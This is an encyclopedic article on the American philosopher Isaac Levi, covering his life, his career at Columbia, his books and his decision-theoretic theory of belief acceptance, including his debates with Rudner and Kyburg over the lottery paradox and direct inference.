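# Isaac Levi: his career and his philosophy of belief, inquiry and decision

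## Levi's life and career, 1930 to 2018

Isaac Levi (June 30, 1930 – December 25, 2018) was an American philosopher who worked on the theory of knowledge and on decision theory, the study of how a rational agent chooses among options. He taught at Columbia University in New York for thirty-seven years and held its John Dewey chair. In nearly everything he wrote, Levi treated settling what to believe as a decision, subject to the same standards of rational choice as an investment or a medical treatment. He held that only the goal differs, since an inquirer wants new information that is free of error rather than, say, a financial return.

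Levi started from what is usually called Bayesian decision theory. A degree of belief is a number between 0 and 1 for how confident a person is that something is true, and Bayesians require these numbers to obey the laws of probability. Levi called a degree of belief a credal probability when a person uses it to weigh options. The person also gives each possible outcome a utility, a number for how good it would be. The expected utility of an option is the average of those utilities, each weighted by its probability, and the Bayesian rule is to choose the option with the highest expected utility. For example, if a bet wins $10 if it rains and loses $4 if it does not, the bettor believes to degree 0.3 that it will rain, and dollars measure utility, then the bet has an expected utility of 0.3 × 10 − 0.7 × 4 = 0.2, slightly better than declining. Levi included candidate beliefs among the options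 a person chooses between.

He also belonged to American pragmatism, the school of Charles Sanders Peirce, William James and John Dewey. Pragmatists treat inquiry as a purposeful activity that begins when something unsettles a belief and ends when a new belief settles the matter. For Levi, the pragmatic part of pragmatism was seeing a "common structure to practical deliberation and cognitive inquiry", a phrase that *The Pragmatism of Isaac Levi* (Olsson, 2006) quotes from a 1991 book. Erik Olsson, a philosopher at Lund University in Sweden, finds the whole program already present in Levi's first book. In Olsson's account, the only fundamental change came in the 1970s, when Levi began to hold that a person can be certain of a belief now and still be open to giving it up later.

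### From the seminary to philosophy

Most of what is on record about Levi's early life comes from Teddy Seidenfeld, a philosopher and statistician at Carnegie Mellon University who wrote his doctoral thesis under Levi. According to Seidenfeld's *A retrospective on Isaac Levi*, Levi was born in New York City, where his father trained as a rabbi at the Jewish Theological Seminary. His parents were Canadians whose families had come from Lithuania and Galicia. His father's work took the family to Birmingham, Alabama, then to Auburn, New York, and in 1941 to Sydney. The next year his father joined the US Army in Australia as its first overseas Jewish chaplain, and his mother took the three children to her parents in Ontario. The family reunited in 1944 in Hot Springs, Arkansas, where Levi acquired a lifelong fondness for the songs of Hank Williams. He finished high school in Detroit in 1947.

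He meant to become a rabbi himself. He enrolled at New York University and entered the Jewish Theological Seminary, where in his first year he shared a scholarship with another student, Judith Rubins. They married on Christmas Day 1951 and had two sons.

When Levi arrived at the seminary, he thought the only rationale for believing in a single God was that God's existence gave morality its basis. Two of his teachers at New York University changed his mind. Sidney Hook, a pragmatist who had studied with Dewey, and Paul Edwards, a critic of religious argument, introduced him to the objections to ontological arguments, which try to prove by reason alone that God exists. Levi concluded that even a sound proof would establish only a fact about what exists, and that no code of conduct follows from such a fact without a value judgment. His religious views had therefore depended on value judgments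 all along. He moved to a mixture of pragmatism and positivism, the doctrine that factual knowledge must be tested against observation, and others at the seminary encouraged him.

Seidenfeld traces much of Levi's later work to this episode. In Levi's decision theory, a person's probabilities, which concern fact, vary independently of their utilities, which concern value. Seidenfeld thinks this reflects Levi's discovery as a student that "ought" does not follow from "is". He calls the reconstruction speculative, though he bases part of it on a "Self-Profile" that Levi published in 1982. Many decision theorists with no such experience also separate probabilities from utilities. The episode may better explain why Levi kept looking for hidden value judgments where others saw only evidence, above all in science.

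### Columbia, Cleveland and Columbia again

Levi began his doctoral studies at Columbia in 1951. Dewey had taught there for decades, and his successor, Ernest Nagel, supervised Levi's thesis. Nagel was a philosopher of science and the first John Dewey Professor of Philosophy. His other students included Henry Kyburg, who developed a rival theory of probability and became Levi's lifelong opponent and friend, and Frederic Schick, who wrote on choice and self-knowledge. The Journal of Philosophy also lists Morton White and Patrick Suppes. Both the Journal and Seidenfeld date Levi's doctorate to 1957. A database profile, PhilPeople's *Isaac Levi*, mistakenly gives 1967, the year his first book came out.

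Nagel often taught that observation in science depends on theory. A chemist who reports a temperature from a thermometer has already accepted something about how liquids expand. Every observation report rests on assumptions that the inquirer has chosen to treat as settled. This idea moved Levi away from the positivist hope of building knowledge on a neutral foundation. It also led him to ask, for the rest of his career, what entitles a person to add an assumption to the settled ones or to remove one.

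Levi learned a different habit from Sidney Morgenbesser, who taught at Columbia and later became the second John Dewey Professor. Morgenbesser insisted that nobody can tell which inferences are legitimate in an inquiry before knowing what the question is. Levi made this idea exact in his theory, where the inquirer first lists the possible answers to a question, and that list determines which information is relevant. Even a true detail has no value for the inquiry if it does not help to choose among those answers.

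In 1957 Levi took his first full-time post, at what is now Case Western Reserve University in Cleveland, and by Seidenfeld's account he taught there until 1970. He worked out his philosophical program during these years. In "Must the Scientist Make Value Judgments?" (1960) and "On the Seriousness of Mistakes" (1962), he argued that scientists need values to decide what to accept, but that these values can be specific to science rather than moral, economic or political. He published *Gambling with Truth*, the book that made his name, in 1967.

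He returned to Columbia in the fall of 1970 and stayed until he retired in 2007. During those years he became the third John Dewey Professor, after Nagel and Morgenbesser. The date is uncertain, since neither Seidenfeld nor The Journal of Philosophy gives one. *Honorary doctor Isaac Levi deceased*, an obituary by the Lund philosophers Olsson and Rabinowicz, says he held the chair for several decades. That is probably an overestimate, since he taught at Columbia for less than four decades in all and had to wait for Morgenbesser to give up the chair. He was emeritus when he died. A later holder of the title was Philip Kitcher, a philosopher of science whose defense of Dewey was the subject of Columbia News' *Columbia's “Brightest Star” in Philosophy, Seen in New Light*.

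According to Olsson and Rabinowicz, besides teaching, Levi put a great deal of work into editing *The Journal of Philosophy*, one of the discipline's leading periodicals.

### The books

The Journal of Philosophy credits Levi with seven books. Seidenfeld's bibliography has nine, three of them collections of papers:

- *Gambling with Truth* (1967) treats the acceptance of a belief as a gamble, in which the inquirer weighs the risk of error against the information to be gained.
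- *The Enterprise of Knowledge* (1980) is the most comprehensive of them. It separates being certain of a belief from being unable to give it up, and it sets out a theory of choice for people whose probabilities are not single numbers. Levi later described it, in an abstract that PhilPeople reproduces, as a prescriptive theory of ideal rationality.
- *Decisions and Revisions* (1984) collects essays on knowledge and value from the preceding decades. Seidenfeld recommends it to newcomers as the book that best captures the man he knew.
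- *Hard Choices* (1986) deals with decisions in which the agent's values conflict and inquiry has not resolved the conflict. It also asks whether people can predict their own choices while they are still deliberating.
- *The Fixation of Belief and Its Undoing* (1991), whose title plays on an essay by Peirce, extends the decision-theoretic approach from gaining beliefs to giving them up.
- *For the Sake of the Argument* (1996) concerns reasoning from suppositions, the kind a person expresses with "if" sentences, and inferences that further information can overturn.
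- *The Covenant of Reason* (1997) gathers papers on rationality. Its central distinction is between what a person's beliefs commit that person to and how well the person lives up to the commitment.
- *Mild Contraction* (2004) is entirely about how to give up a belief at the least cost in information, and revises the answer of the earlier books.
- *Pragmatism and Inquiry* (2012) is a last selection of essays, and came out when he was in his early eighties.

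Levi also wrote many papers, and PhilPeople lists 165 publications in all. Olsson and Rabinowicz, who admired him, concede that his texts are sometimes demanding. This is partly because he built each book on distinctions from the earlier ones, so a reader who starts with *Mild Contraction* will meet a vocabulary he developed over thirty-seven years.

### Collaborators, rivals and students

Levi published mostly alone, but some of his joint papers mattered to his larger program. He wrote "Belief and Disposition" (1964) with Morgenbesser. Levi later developed from it an account on which a disposition, such as the solubility of sugar, is a placeholder tied to a test, such as putting the sugar in water. He used this idea in *The Enterprise of Knowledge* to explain both objective chance and degrees of belief. The test for a degree of belief is how the person decides. In 2003, he wrote a paper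 with Seidenfeld and the statisticians Mark Schervish and Joseph Kadane on extensions of expected utility theory, which examined the limits of comparing options two at a time. The bibliography at Philosophie.ch also lists work with Horacio Arló-Costa and André Fuhrmann, who both wrote on belief change, and a 1983 volume of essays in honor of Morgenbesser that Levi helped edit.

Levi and Kyburg in effect argued for fifty years about when evidence justifies accepting a claim and how statistics should guide degrees of belief. Levi thought that Kyburg's rules conflicted with elementary Bayesian reasoning. In 1982 Reidel published a volume on the two of them in its *Profiles* series. At Columbia's commencement that year, Levi presented Kyburg with the university's Butler Medal for Philosophy in Silver, which Nagel had received in 1980. Levi's last talk to the international society for the study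 of imprecise probabilities, in 2009, was a tribute to Kyburg titled "Busting Bayes".

Levi's doctoral students continued the technical side of his work. The Journal of Philosophy names three: Seidenfeld, Arló-Costa and Eleonora Cresto. Seidenfeld and Cresto continued to work on agents whose probabilities or utilities are unsettled, while Arló-Costa tried to connect Levi's account of belief change with computer scientists' work on the same subject. According to Wikipedia's *Isaac Levi*, Levi also mentored Cheryl Misak, a scholar of Peirce, during a year she spent at Columbia. In a 2006 essay, Misak argued that Levi's views were closer to Peirce's than he supposed.

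His influence was unusually strong in Sweden. Olsson and Rabinowicz say he influenced work at Lund and Uppsala on the theory of rational choice and on belief revision, the branch of philosophical logic that studies how a body of beliefs should change when someone adds or removes one. They think belief revision would not have been the same without *The Enterprise of Knowledge* and the books after it. They also credit him with laying the foundation for formal epistemology, which studies knowledge and belief with mathematical models. Kyburg, Suppes and others were building such models at the same time, so he was not the field's only founder.

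### Honors, and his manner in debate

The American Academy of Arts and Sciences elected Levi a member in 1986. Its profile, *Isaac Levi*, highlights his decision-theoretic treatment of belief change, which covers removing beliefs as well as adding them, and notes that his work on indeterminate probability bears on statistical reasoning and conflicts of value. Lund University gave him an honorary doctorate in 1988, after its philosophy department nominated him.

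Olsson edited *Knowledge and Inquiry: Essays on the Pragmatism of Isaac Levi*, which Cambridge University Press published in 2006. The contributors included Kyburg, and most of them disagreed with Levi. Kitcher argued that Levi's account of inquiry needed to make more room for the social factors that shape belief. The Cambridge philosopher D. H. Mellor argued that Levi's view of how knowledge of chances should guide degrees of belief differed less from its rivals than Levi thought. Levi replied to his critics at the end of the book.

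Disagreement of this kind seems to have suited him. Olsson and Rabinowicz remember him as friendly, considerate and perhaps a little withdrawn in private, but say he could be "tough and straightforward" in debate. If he disliked what a speaker had said, he soon made it known. He could also be generous with praise, and younger researchers in particular found him encouraging. He ignored intellectual fashion, and there was more than one anecdote about his stubbornness, but he changed his theory in his seventies after Olsson objected in 2003 that it offered no rational way out of an inconsistent set of beliefs.

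Catherine Herfeld, a philosopher at Leibniz University Hannover, interviewed Levi for *Conversations on Rational Choice*, which Cambridge University Press published online in December 2025. Herfeld (2025) recounts in *Rational Choice in Philosophy* that she visited the Levis' apartment near Columbia in March, a few months before his eighty-fourth birthday, which puts the meeting in 2014. They talked for three hours, and she did not notice that her recorder's batteries had died. She found him sharp, critical and very funny. He was still going to talks and seminars in the philosophy department, where people knew him as a provocative discussant.

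Herfeld also found him "slightly cynical", which she put down to disappointment that decision theorists might not have given his contributions the attention he had hoped for. This was one visitor's impression from one afternoon, but it fits with Seidenfeld's view, written after Levi's death, that one of his main distinctions in the theory of probability is still undervalued. Levi distinguished a person who has a definite degree of belief but has not managed to identify it from a person who is not committed to any single degree. His honors are only weak evidence against Herfeld's reading, because they came largely from philosophers, whereas much of decision theory belongs to economists, statisticians and psychologists. Her book reflects that balance. The table of contents, which the economist and fellow interviewee Alvin Roth posted in *A philosopher interviews economists about rational choice*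 (Roth 2026), lists interviews with Kenneth Arrow, Thomas Schelling and Daniel Kahneman, and Levi shares the chapter on philosophy with Suppes and L. A. Paul.

Levi died on December 25, 2018, at 88, on his sixty-seventh wedding anniversary. A memorial conference was held at Columbia's philosophy department on September 28, 2019, and PhilEvents' *Isaac Levi Memorial Conference* lists the program. Seidenfeld opened the conference with a talk on conditional probability, Cresto spoke on indeterminate utilities, and Nils-Eric Sahlin, another of the Swedish philosophers Levi had influenced, spoke on the lessons of Levi's decision theory. Kitcher and several of Levi's Columbia colleagues joined a panel on what they had learned from him, and a service followed in the university chapel.

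*The Journal of Philosophy* awards an Isaac Levi Prize of $10,000, with publication, for an article on one of the subjects he cared about, including decision theory, Peirce's pragmatism, social choice and what the journal calls the ethics of controversy. Graduate students and scholars who received their doctorates within the past two years may enter. Andrew Bollhagen won the first prize in 2020 with "Hempel's Raven Revisited", on a puzzle about what counts as evidence for a generalization, and Daniel Hoek won in 2021 with "Questions in Action". The committee selected nobody in 2022. Akshath Jitendranath won in 2023 with "Optimization and Beyond". Daily Nous' *Molinari Wins Journal of Philosophy's Levi Prize* (2024) reported the most recent award, to Giacomo Molinari, then a doctoral student at Bristol, for "Deference Principles for Imprecise Credences". The prize has since moved to a three-year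 cycle, and the next competition opens on January 1, 2027.

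## Accepting a belief as a decision

Levi began to treat belief as a decision during a dispute about values in science, which the American philosopher Richard Rudner had sharpened with *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953). Rudner believed that scientists make value judgments as part of their work, but he thought the usual arguments for this view were weak. Those arguments were that somebody has to choose which problems to study, and that scientists have biases like everyone else. A defender of value-free science could grant both points and reply that the choice of problem comes before the science, and that a good scientist keeps the biases out.

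Rudner's own argument concerned scientific method itself, which involves accepting and rejecting hypotheses. Evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how serious a mistake would be "in the typically ethical sense". People want very strong evidence before accepting that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxic ingredient, because a mistake could kill, and much weaker evidence before accepting that a batch of belt buckles is free of defects. Researchers make the same choice when they set a significance level in statistics. In Rudner's gloss, a researcher who works at the 5 percent level is willing to be wrong one time in twenty, and no theory establishes 5 percent as the right figure.

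In 1956 Richard Jeffrey, a philosopher of probability, tried to avoid this problem by suggesting that scientists could report how probable a hypothesis is and leave it to others to decide what to do. Rudner had already replied that to determine that a hypothesis has probability p is to accept another hypothesis, that its probability is p, so the question of how much evidence is enough comes up again.

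### Levi's reply to Rudner

Levi's 1960 paper rejected both positions. Audi (1982), in *On the Moral Neutrality of Scientific Acceptance*, quotes him as saying that Jeffrey's way out was "like crashing into Scylla to avoid Charybdis". Levi agreed with Rudner that scientists accept hypotheses, but he denied that accepting a hypothesis means choosing to act on it for some particular purpose. An astronomer can accept that a comet will return in 2061 without having any practical purpose. Levi also agreed that scientists need some minimum probability for acceptance, but the canons of scientific inference might set that minimum, rather than the preferences of scientists or the people they work for. He conceded that committing oneself to those canons is a value judgment, and claimed only that a scientist who has made that commitment needs no further value judgments.

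In 1960 he left open whether the canons give every investigator the same minimum. According to Olsson's *Levi and the Lottery* (2006), Levi proposed in "On the Seriousness of Mistakes" (1962) that the degree of caution can vary with the context. Two scientists with the same evidence may then accept different things without either being irrational. For Levi, their disagreement remains scientific because each weighs the risk of error against information, without considering money or lives. Olsson writes that Levi counted logical strength, simplicity and explanatory power as information, in addition to the number of facts, and grouped them together as informational value.

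Levi's later work also undermines Rudner's answer to Jeffrey. Suppose a scientist is unsure whether a coin's chance of landing heads is 0.4 or 0.6, and finds the two equally likely. Her degree of belief in heads is 0.5. If having that degree of belief meant believing that the chance is 0.5, she would have ruled out both hypotheses she is unsure about. So assigning a probability is not the same as accepting a hypothesis about a probability, and Rudner's regress does not arise. This helps Jeffrey, but Levi still disagreed with him, because a scientist who accepts nothing has no settled assumptions from which to work out probabilities.

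Audi sides with Levi on the main point. He distinguishes whether the hypothesis that a drug is safe is scientifically acceptable from whether it is reasonable to put the drug into general use. A scientist may accept the hypothesis and still think general use unreasonable. In Audi's words, "One may embrace before one is ready to trust". He adds that she need not refuse to act on the hypothesis in every case, since she might well take the drug herself if her life depended on it.

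Levi's mature theory has little room for this kind of acceptance. He came to hold that an accepted answer becomes a full belief, which the person takes as certain and relies on in both inquiry and action. A scientist who is certain that a drug is safe sees no risk in selling it. The harm a mistake would do to patients therefore seems relevant to whether she should accept the hypothesis at all, which was Rudner's point. She could be more cautious and suspend judgment, but it is hard to see what would justify the extra caution except the risk to patients. The debate continues, and Henschen maintains in *How strong is the argument from inductive risk?* that Heather Douglas and Torsten Wilholt, two recent defenders of Rudner's conclusion, have refuted neither Jeffrey's objection nor Levi's. The objection Henschen credits to Levi depends on separating decisions about what to believe from decisions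 about how to act, so it fits Levi's 1960 view better than his later one.

### The rule of *Gambling with Truth*

In *Gambling with Truth* (1967), Levi expressed the two scientific values, truth and information, in a formula. *A Critical Exposition of Isaac Levi's Epistemology* (Tamminga, 2003) places the book in the research program that followed Rudolf Carnap's *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950), which used probability theory to make reasoning beyond the evidence exact. Levi wanted a rule for when to go further and accept an answer.

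The inquirer starts with a question and a list of k rival answers, exactly one of which is true. She may accept a single answer, reject some and suspend judgment among the rest, or reject none. Let A be the claim that the true answer is among the m answers she leaves open. The content of A is 1 − m/k, the share of the answers that A rules out. A has content 0 if she rejects nothing and 0.9 if she settles on one answer out of ten.

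Levi valued accepting A as a weighted sum of truth and content, with weight α on truth:

- if A is true, accepting it is worth α + (1 − α)(1 − m/k);
- if A is false, accepting it is worth (1 − α)(1 − m/k).

Levi required α to be at least 1/2. The least informative truth is worth α and no falsehood is worth more than 1 − α, so with this restriction the inquirer never prefers a falsehood, however informative, to a truth.

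If p(A) is the credal probability of A, the expected value of accepting A is α p(A) + (1 − α)(1 − m/k). Dividing by α does not change which option comes out best, and gives

p(A) + b(1 − m/k), where b = (1 − α)/α.

The probability of A is the sum of the probabilities of the m answers it leaves open, so the expression equals b plus, for each of those answers, its probability minus b/k. To get the highest total, the inquirer keeps every answer whose probability is above b/k and rejects every answer whose probability is below it. When an answer's probability is exactly b/k, the total is the same either way. Levi settled ties in favor of suspending judgment, so the answer stays open.

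The number b, called the boldness index, measures how much risk of error the inquirer accepts in exchange for information. At b = 0 she cares only about truth and rejects nothing that has any probability of being true. At b = 1, the largest permitted value, she gives truth and content equal weight. This upper limit also prevents her from contradicting herself. The k probabilities add up to 1, so at least one is 1/k or more, and the rule can never require her to reject every answer on the list.

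Suppose three answers have probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The table gives p(A) + b(1 − m/k) for three options at three levels of boldness.

| | b = 1 | b = 0.75 | b = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reject an answer below | 0.333 | 0.250 | 0.167 |
| Accept the first answer | 1.167 | 1.000 | 0.833 |
| Accept "the first or the second" | 1.133 | 1.050 | 0.967 |
| Reject nothing | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

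Only the first answer remains at b = 1, the first two at b = 0.75, and all three at b = 0.5.

The boldest inquirer in this example becomes certain of something that was as likely to be false as true, and the rule can produce worse results. If one of a hundred answers has probability 0.02 and the other ninety-nine share the remaining 0.98 equally, each of the ninety-nine has a probability of about 0.0099. That is below 1/100, so at b = 1 the inquirer rejects them all and accepts an answer that is 98 percent likely to be false. This happens only when b is above about 0.99, and Levi could say that nobody should be so bold, but the formula itself doesn't determine how bold to be.

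The verdict also depends on how the inquirer divides up the question. Suppose the first answer in the three-answer example is split into two versions, each with probability 0.25. With four answers, the threshold at b = 0.75 falls from 0.25 to 0.1875. The inquirer now keeps the answer with probability 0.2, which she rejected before, though she has no new evidence about it. To some extent Levi wanted this result, since he had learned from Morgenbesser that good inference depends on the question. But in "Information and Inference", a paper from the same year as the book, he allowed answers to have unequal shares of informational value, and an answer's threshold became b times its share. If the two versions split the original answer's one-third share, the threshold for the answer with probability 0.2 stays at 0.25, and she still rejects that answer.

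The dependence on questions also affects the dispute with Rudner, whose opponents had placed the choice of problem outside scientific method. Under Levi's rule, the choice of question helps determine which answer the inquirer accepts, so the values that guide that choice have some influence on the result.

Rott (2006), in *The value of truth and the value of information*, finds this account of adding beliefs more successful than Levi's account of giving them up, which relies only on the value of information.

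### The lottery

In 1961 Kyburg published a puzzle that has been a standard test for rules of acceptance ever since. A fair lottery has 1,000 tickets and exactly one winner. Each ticket has a probability of 0.999 of losing. If that is high enough for acceptance, an inquirer may believe of each ticket that it will lose. Together these beliefs imply that no ticket wins, but she knows that one will.

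Under Levi's rule, what she accepts depends on the question she asks. If she asks which ticket will win, there are 1,000 answers, each with probability 0.001. The threshold for rejection is b/1,000, where b is her boldness index. This is never more than 0.001, so she rejects none of the answers, however bold she is. If she asks only whether ticket 1 will win, there are two answers and the threshold is b/2. The answer "ticket 1 will win" has probability 0.001, so she rejects it if b is above 0.002. Even a modestly bold inquirer therefore accepts that ticket 1 will lose.

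She might then ask the two-answer question about every ticket in turn. Olsson considers this case for a lottery of a million tickets and an inquirer who accepts whatever has a probability of at least 0.99. Each time she accepts that a ticket will lose, the remaining tickets become more likely to win. When 99 are left, each has a probability of only 98/99 of losing, slightly less than 0.99, so she has to stop. Similarly, under Levi's own rule, with 1,000 tickets and b = 0.5, she stops when four are left, because each then has a probability of exactly 0.25 of winning.

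She could also answer all the questions separately and then add the answers to her beliefs all at once, which would produce the contradiction. Levi's theory does not allow this, because the answers belong to different inquiries. Olsson thinks the ban does no harm, since an inquirer gains nothing by pooling answers that she could not gain by taking the questions one at a time. But if the inquirer with b = 0.5 takes them one at a time, she ends up certain that the winner is one of four tickets, and which four depends only on the order in which she asked. Her beliefs are consistent, but it is hard to see why anyone should hold them about a fair lottery.

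Olsson's own objection concerns knowledge. Levi held that knowledge is simply true belief. Someone who fully believes a thing has no doubt about it and no need to justify it to herself, so from her point of view what she fully believes and what she knows are the same. Suppose a lottery ticket holder accepts that her ticket will lose, and it does. On Levi's account she knew it would, but most people would say that she did not. Turri's *Knowledge Attributions and Lottery Cases* reports experimental evidence for this: when someone learns only that 99 percent of tickets lose, people judge that she does not know her ticket will lose.

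Olsson argues that the traditional definition of knowledge as justified true belief does not help, because most of its defenders would call the ticket holder's belief justified. He proposes to keep Levi's rule of acceptance but replace Levi's account of knowledge. On his account, which follows a remark of Wittgenstein's, a person knows something only if any reasonable person in her position would know it too. Many reasonable people hold lottery tickets without ruling out that they will win, so the ticket holder does not know that she will lose, even if she is certain of it.

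In *Replies* (2006), in the same volume, Levi again endorsed Peirce's position that changing a belief needs justification and keeping one does not. But he had conceded in 1997 that saying someone "knows" may mean that the person can justify the belief to others. That is close to Olsson's proposal, and in that sense Levi could agree that the ticket holder does not know. Their remaining disagreement is mostly about which sense of the word matters for inquiry. Olsson thinks the social sense does, because people use claims to knowledge to pass on information without repeating the reasons for it.

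The ticket holder has a more practical problem. As Tamminga explains, an inquirer assigns credal probability 1 to everything she fully believes. If the prize is $100,000, her ticket has an expected value of $100 before she accepts that it will lose and $0 afterwards, so she should gladly sell it for a dollar. Yet she accepted that the ticket would lose only because she asked a question out of curiosity, with a degree of boldness suited to that purpose. A defender of Levi can say that someone with money at stake should ask which ticket will win, and so suspend judgment. But then what she believes depends on her practical interests.

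### Kyburg's rule of high probability

Kyburg instead responded to his puzzle by keeping the rule that a person may accept whatever is sufficiently probable and giving up the requirement that people accept the joint consequences of what they accept. The inquirer accepts each of the 1,000 statements that a particular ticket will lose, but not the statement that all the tickets will lose. Kyburg considered this consistent enough because no single statement she accepts contradicts what she knew at the start. He wrote in 1963 that it was as rational to accept that a given ticket will not win as to accept any statistical hypothesis he could think of. Levi replied in 1965 that he could think of no case in which suspending judgment was more rational than it is about the outcome of a fair lottery.

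Levi later gave Kyburg three choices, which Olsson reports from *For the Sake of the Argument*. If Kyburg wanted to avoid error, he should reject the rule of high probability, since it guarantees a false belief in the lottery. If he kept the rule, he had to either stop caring about error or say that accepting a claim does not remove doubt about it. Luc Bovens and James Hawthorne in effect took the third option in 1999 by defining a belief as any claim in which a person's confidence reaches some threshold. Their believer can consistently believe of every ticket that it will lose, because she never treats any of these beliefs as settled. Olsson objects that she then does nothing with her beliefs. If she reasons and acts from her degrees of confidence alone, she has no reason to single out those above the threshold and call them beliefs.

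Later work on epistemic utility shows that treating belief as a decision does not by itself rule out Kyburg's position. Philosophers in this field, like Levi, score beliefs by purely intellectual standards and ask which have the highest expected score. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* (2011) describes a version, developed from work by Carl Hempel, in which each true belief gains R points, each false one loses W points, and a person's score is the total. The best policy is then to believe whatever has a probability above W/(R + W). With R = 1 and W = 9, the threshold is 0.9. In the lottery, someone who believes of each of the 1,000 tickets that it will lose is certain to have 999 true beliefs and one false one, for a score of 999 − 9 = 990, while someone who suspends judgment scores 0.

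Levi's formula instead gives one score to everything the inquirer accepts in answer to a question. Rejecting all 1,000 answers to "which ticket will win?" has maximum content and no chance of being true, so its value is b, which is never more than 1, the value of rejecting nothing. The choice between the two ways of scoring depends on what beliefs are for. If a person only wants to be right about as many separate matters as possible, one error in a thousand matters little. But if she uses her beliefs together as premises, a contradiction among them makes them useless, because in standard logic anything follows from a contradiction. Levi thought of beliefs as premises, and on that view his position on the lottery was the stronger one.

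### Petersen the Swede

Levi's rule needs probabilities, and he and Kyburg also disagreed about how to get them. Both thought that statistics should guide a person's degrees of belief about single cases, a step philosophers call direct inference. This is difficult because an individual belongs to many groups, and each may have different statistics.

Their example was a man named Petersen. The inquirer knows that he is a Swede who lives in Malmö and that 90 percent of Swedes are Protestants. She also knows that the proportion of Protestants in Malmö is 85, 91 or 95 percent, but not which. Kyburg preferred the narrower group when its statistics conflicted with those of the wider one. Otherwise he used whichever figure was more exact. The figures for Malmö range from 85 to 95 percent, which is compatible with 90, so by his rule the probability that Petersen is a Protestant is 0.90, the exact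 figure for Sweden.

Levi asked what happens if the inquirer learns a little more. If she finds out that the Malmö figure is not 95 percent, it must be 85 or 91. That range still includes 90, so Kyburg's rule again gives 0.90. If she instead finds out that the figure is not 91 percent, it must be 85 or 95, and the rule also gives 0.90. Yet if she learned the exact figure, Kyburg would tell her to use it.

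For a Bayesian, a person who is unsure of the Malmö figure should average the possible figures, weighting each by how probable she thinks it is. An average of 0.85 and 0.91 equals 0.90 only if 0.91 has five times the weight of 0.85, because it is five times as close to 0.90. An average of 0.85 and 0.95 equals 0.90 only if the two have equal weight. When evidence rules out one hypothesis, Bayesian updating leaves the ratio between the others unchanged, so the same ratios must have held before she learned anything. The weights on 85, 91 and 95 percent were therefore 1 : 5 : 1, and her original probability should have been

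(0.85 + 5 × 0.91 + 0.95)/7 ≈ 0.907.

Kyburg's rule gives 0.90. The gap is small, but no set of weights fits all three of his verdicts, so an inquirer who follows his rule cannot be updating in the Bayesian way.

Whether this refutes Kyburg depends on how strictly an inquirer must follow Bayesian updating. Kyburg can answer that probabilities come from known frequencies and that the inquirer has no frequencies for hypotheses about Malmö, so there were never any probabilities to keep in proportion. But his rule still gives up a principle that most theories of probability treat as basic.

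In his later reply, *Levi, Petersen, and Direct Inference*, Kyburg praised how precisely Levi had set out the issues in 1981, then raised a problem for Levi's position. Levi held that direct inference should start from chances, meaning the tendencies of a process to produce its various outcomes. On this view, an inquirer who knows that 90 percent of Swedes are Protestants can conclude nothing about Petersen without also knowing something about how he was picked. Kyburg pointed out that if someone draws Petersen at random from among Swedes, the frequency of 0.9 yields a chance of 0.9 that he is a Protestant. Knowledge of frequencies then gives knowledge of chances, and Kyburg argued that applying this principle generally leads to trivial results.

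Levi's approach also gives less definite answers. Suppose an inquirer knows the chances under each hypothesis about Malmö but has no reason to weight the hypotheses one way rather than another. Any probability from 0.85 to 0.95 that Petersen is a Protestant is then permissible for her, and she is not committed to a single value. Kyburg could give an insurer one number for setting a premium, while Levi would have to explain how to set it using a range.

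## Certainty that can be given up

An inquirer who follows Levi's rule for accepting answers becomes certain of things that were only probable before. Some of them will be false, so she needs a way to give up beliefs as well as add them. But if she is certain of a belief, she sees no chance that it is wrong, so it is not obvious why she should ever drop it. Levi's solution relied on ideas from Peirce and Dewey, though he had to change what he took from each.

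### What Levi took from Peirce and Dewey

René Descartes proposed to doubt everything that could conceivably be false and to rebuild knowledge from whatever survived. Peirce thought this was only "paper" doubt, since writing down a question does not make anyone unsure of the answer. He held that real doubt needs a reason, usually a surprise. This was the basis for Levi's view that only changes of belief need justifying. Levi called this principle "doxastic inertia", according to Gava's *Isaac Levi, Pragmatism and Inquiry*, a 2014 review of Levi's last book.

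Olsson illustrates this with a case from Levi's *Mild Contraction* (2004). Before the invasion of Iraq, George W. Bush and his associates were presumably certain that Saddam Hussein had weapons of mass destruction. If so, they had no need to justify this belief to themselves and saw no point in letting the weapons inspectors continue, though they arguably owed the public and the United Nations a justification. The case is awkward for Levi because the belief was false and further inspections might have shown this. A review of *Knowledge and Inquiry* objects more generally that Levi does not explain why people gather evidence to test what they already believe. He could answer that they want to convince others, or that they have already begun to doubt. But neither answer would cover an engineer who is sure that a bridge is safe and still tests it for her own sake.

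Levi thought most theories of knowledge were too concerned with where beliefs come from. Some philosophers require a belief to come from a reliable process, and others require it to rest on secure first principles. In *Truth, fallibility and the growth of knowledge* (1983), Levi replied that "our interesting beliefs are born on the wrong side of the blanket". In *The Enterprise of Knowledge* (1980), he urged philosophers to study how to improve knowledge instead.

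Levi also adopted Peirce's rule against blocking the road of inquiry. One way to block it is to declare that something can never be known. The French philosopher Auguste Comte said this about the chemical composition of the stars, shortly before the spectroscope made it possible to find out. Peirce thought that claiming absolute certainty about matters of fact blocked inquiry too. Levi disagreed, because someone who is certain now can still change her mind later.

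Levi took from Dewey the idea that scientific inquiry and practical deliberation share a common structure, and inferred that a person should rely on the same full beliefs in both. These beliefs determine what is seriously possible for her, meaning what she has not ruled out. It is logically possible for a tossed coin to fly off towards Alpha Centauri, but someone who knows how coins behave can ignore this possibility, whether she is betting on the toss or studying it. Peirce seemed to want a different standard for each activity, writing that action requires belief without reservation, while a scientist must be "ready to dump his whole cart-load of beliefs" when experience goes against them. Levi criticized him for this in 1980, but later told Olsson that he no longer found that reading of the passage plausible.

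### The trouble with aiming at the final truth

Peirce thought that inquirers should aim at the truth, which he understood as the opinion they would reach at the end of inquiry. Levi argued that this aim makes it irrational to give up any belief, yet Peirce also insisted that any belief may need correcting. Suppose a geologist is certain that a rock is volcanic and wants to end up with the complete, true account of the world. As she sees it, that account includes the statement that the rock is volcanic. If she gives up this belief, she may never regain it, and may come to believe the opposite. Adding beliefs can bring her closer to her goal, but giving one up risks losing progress she has already made.

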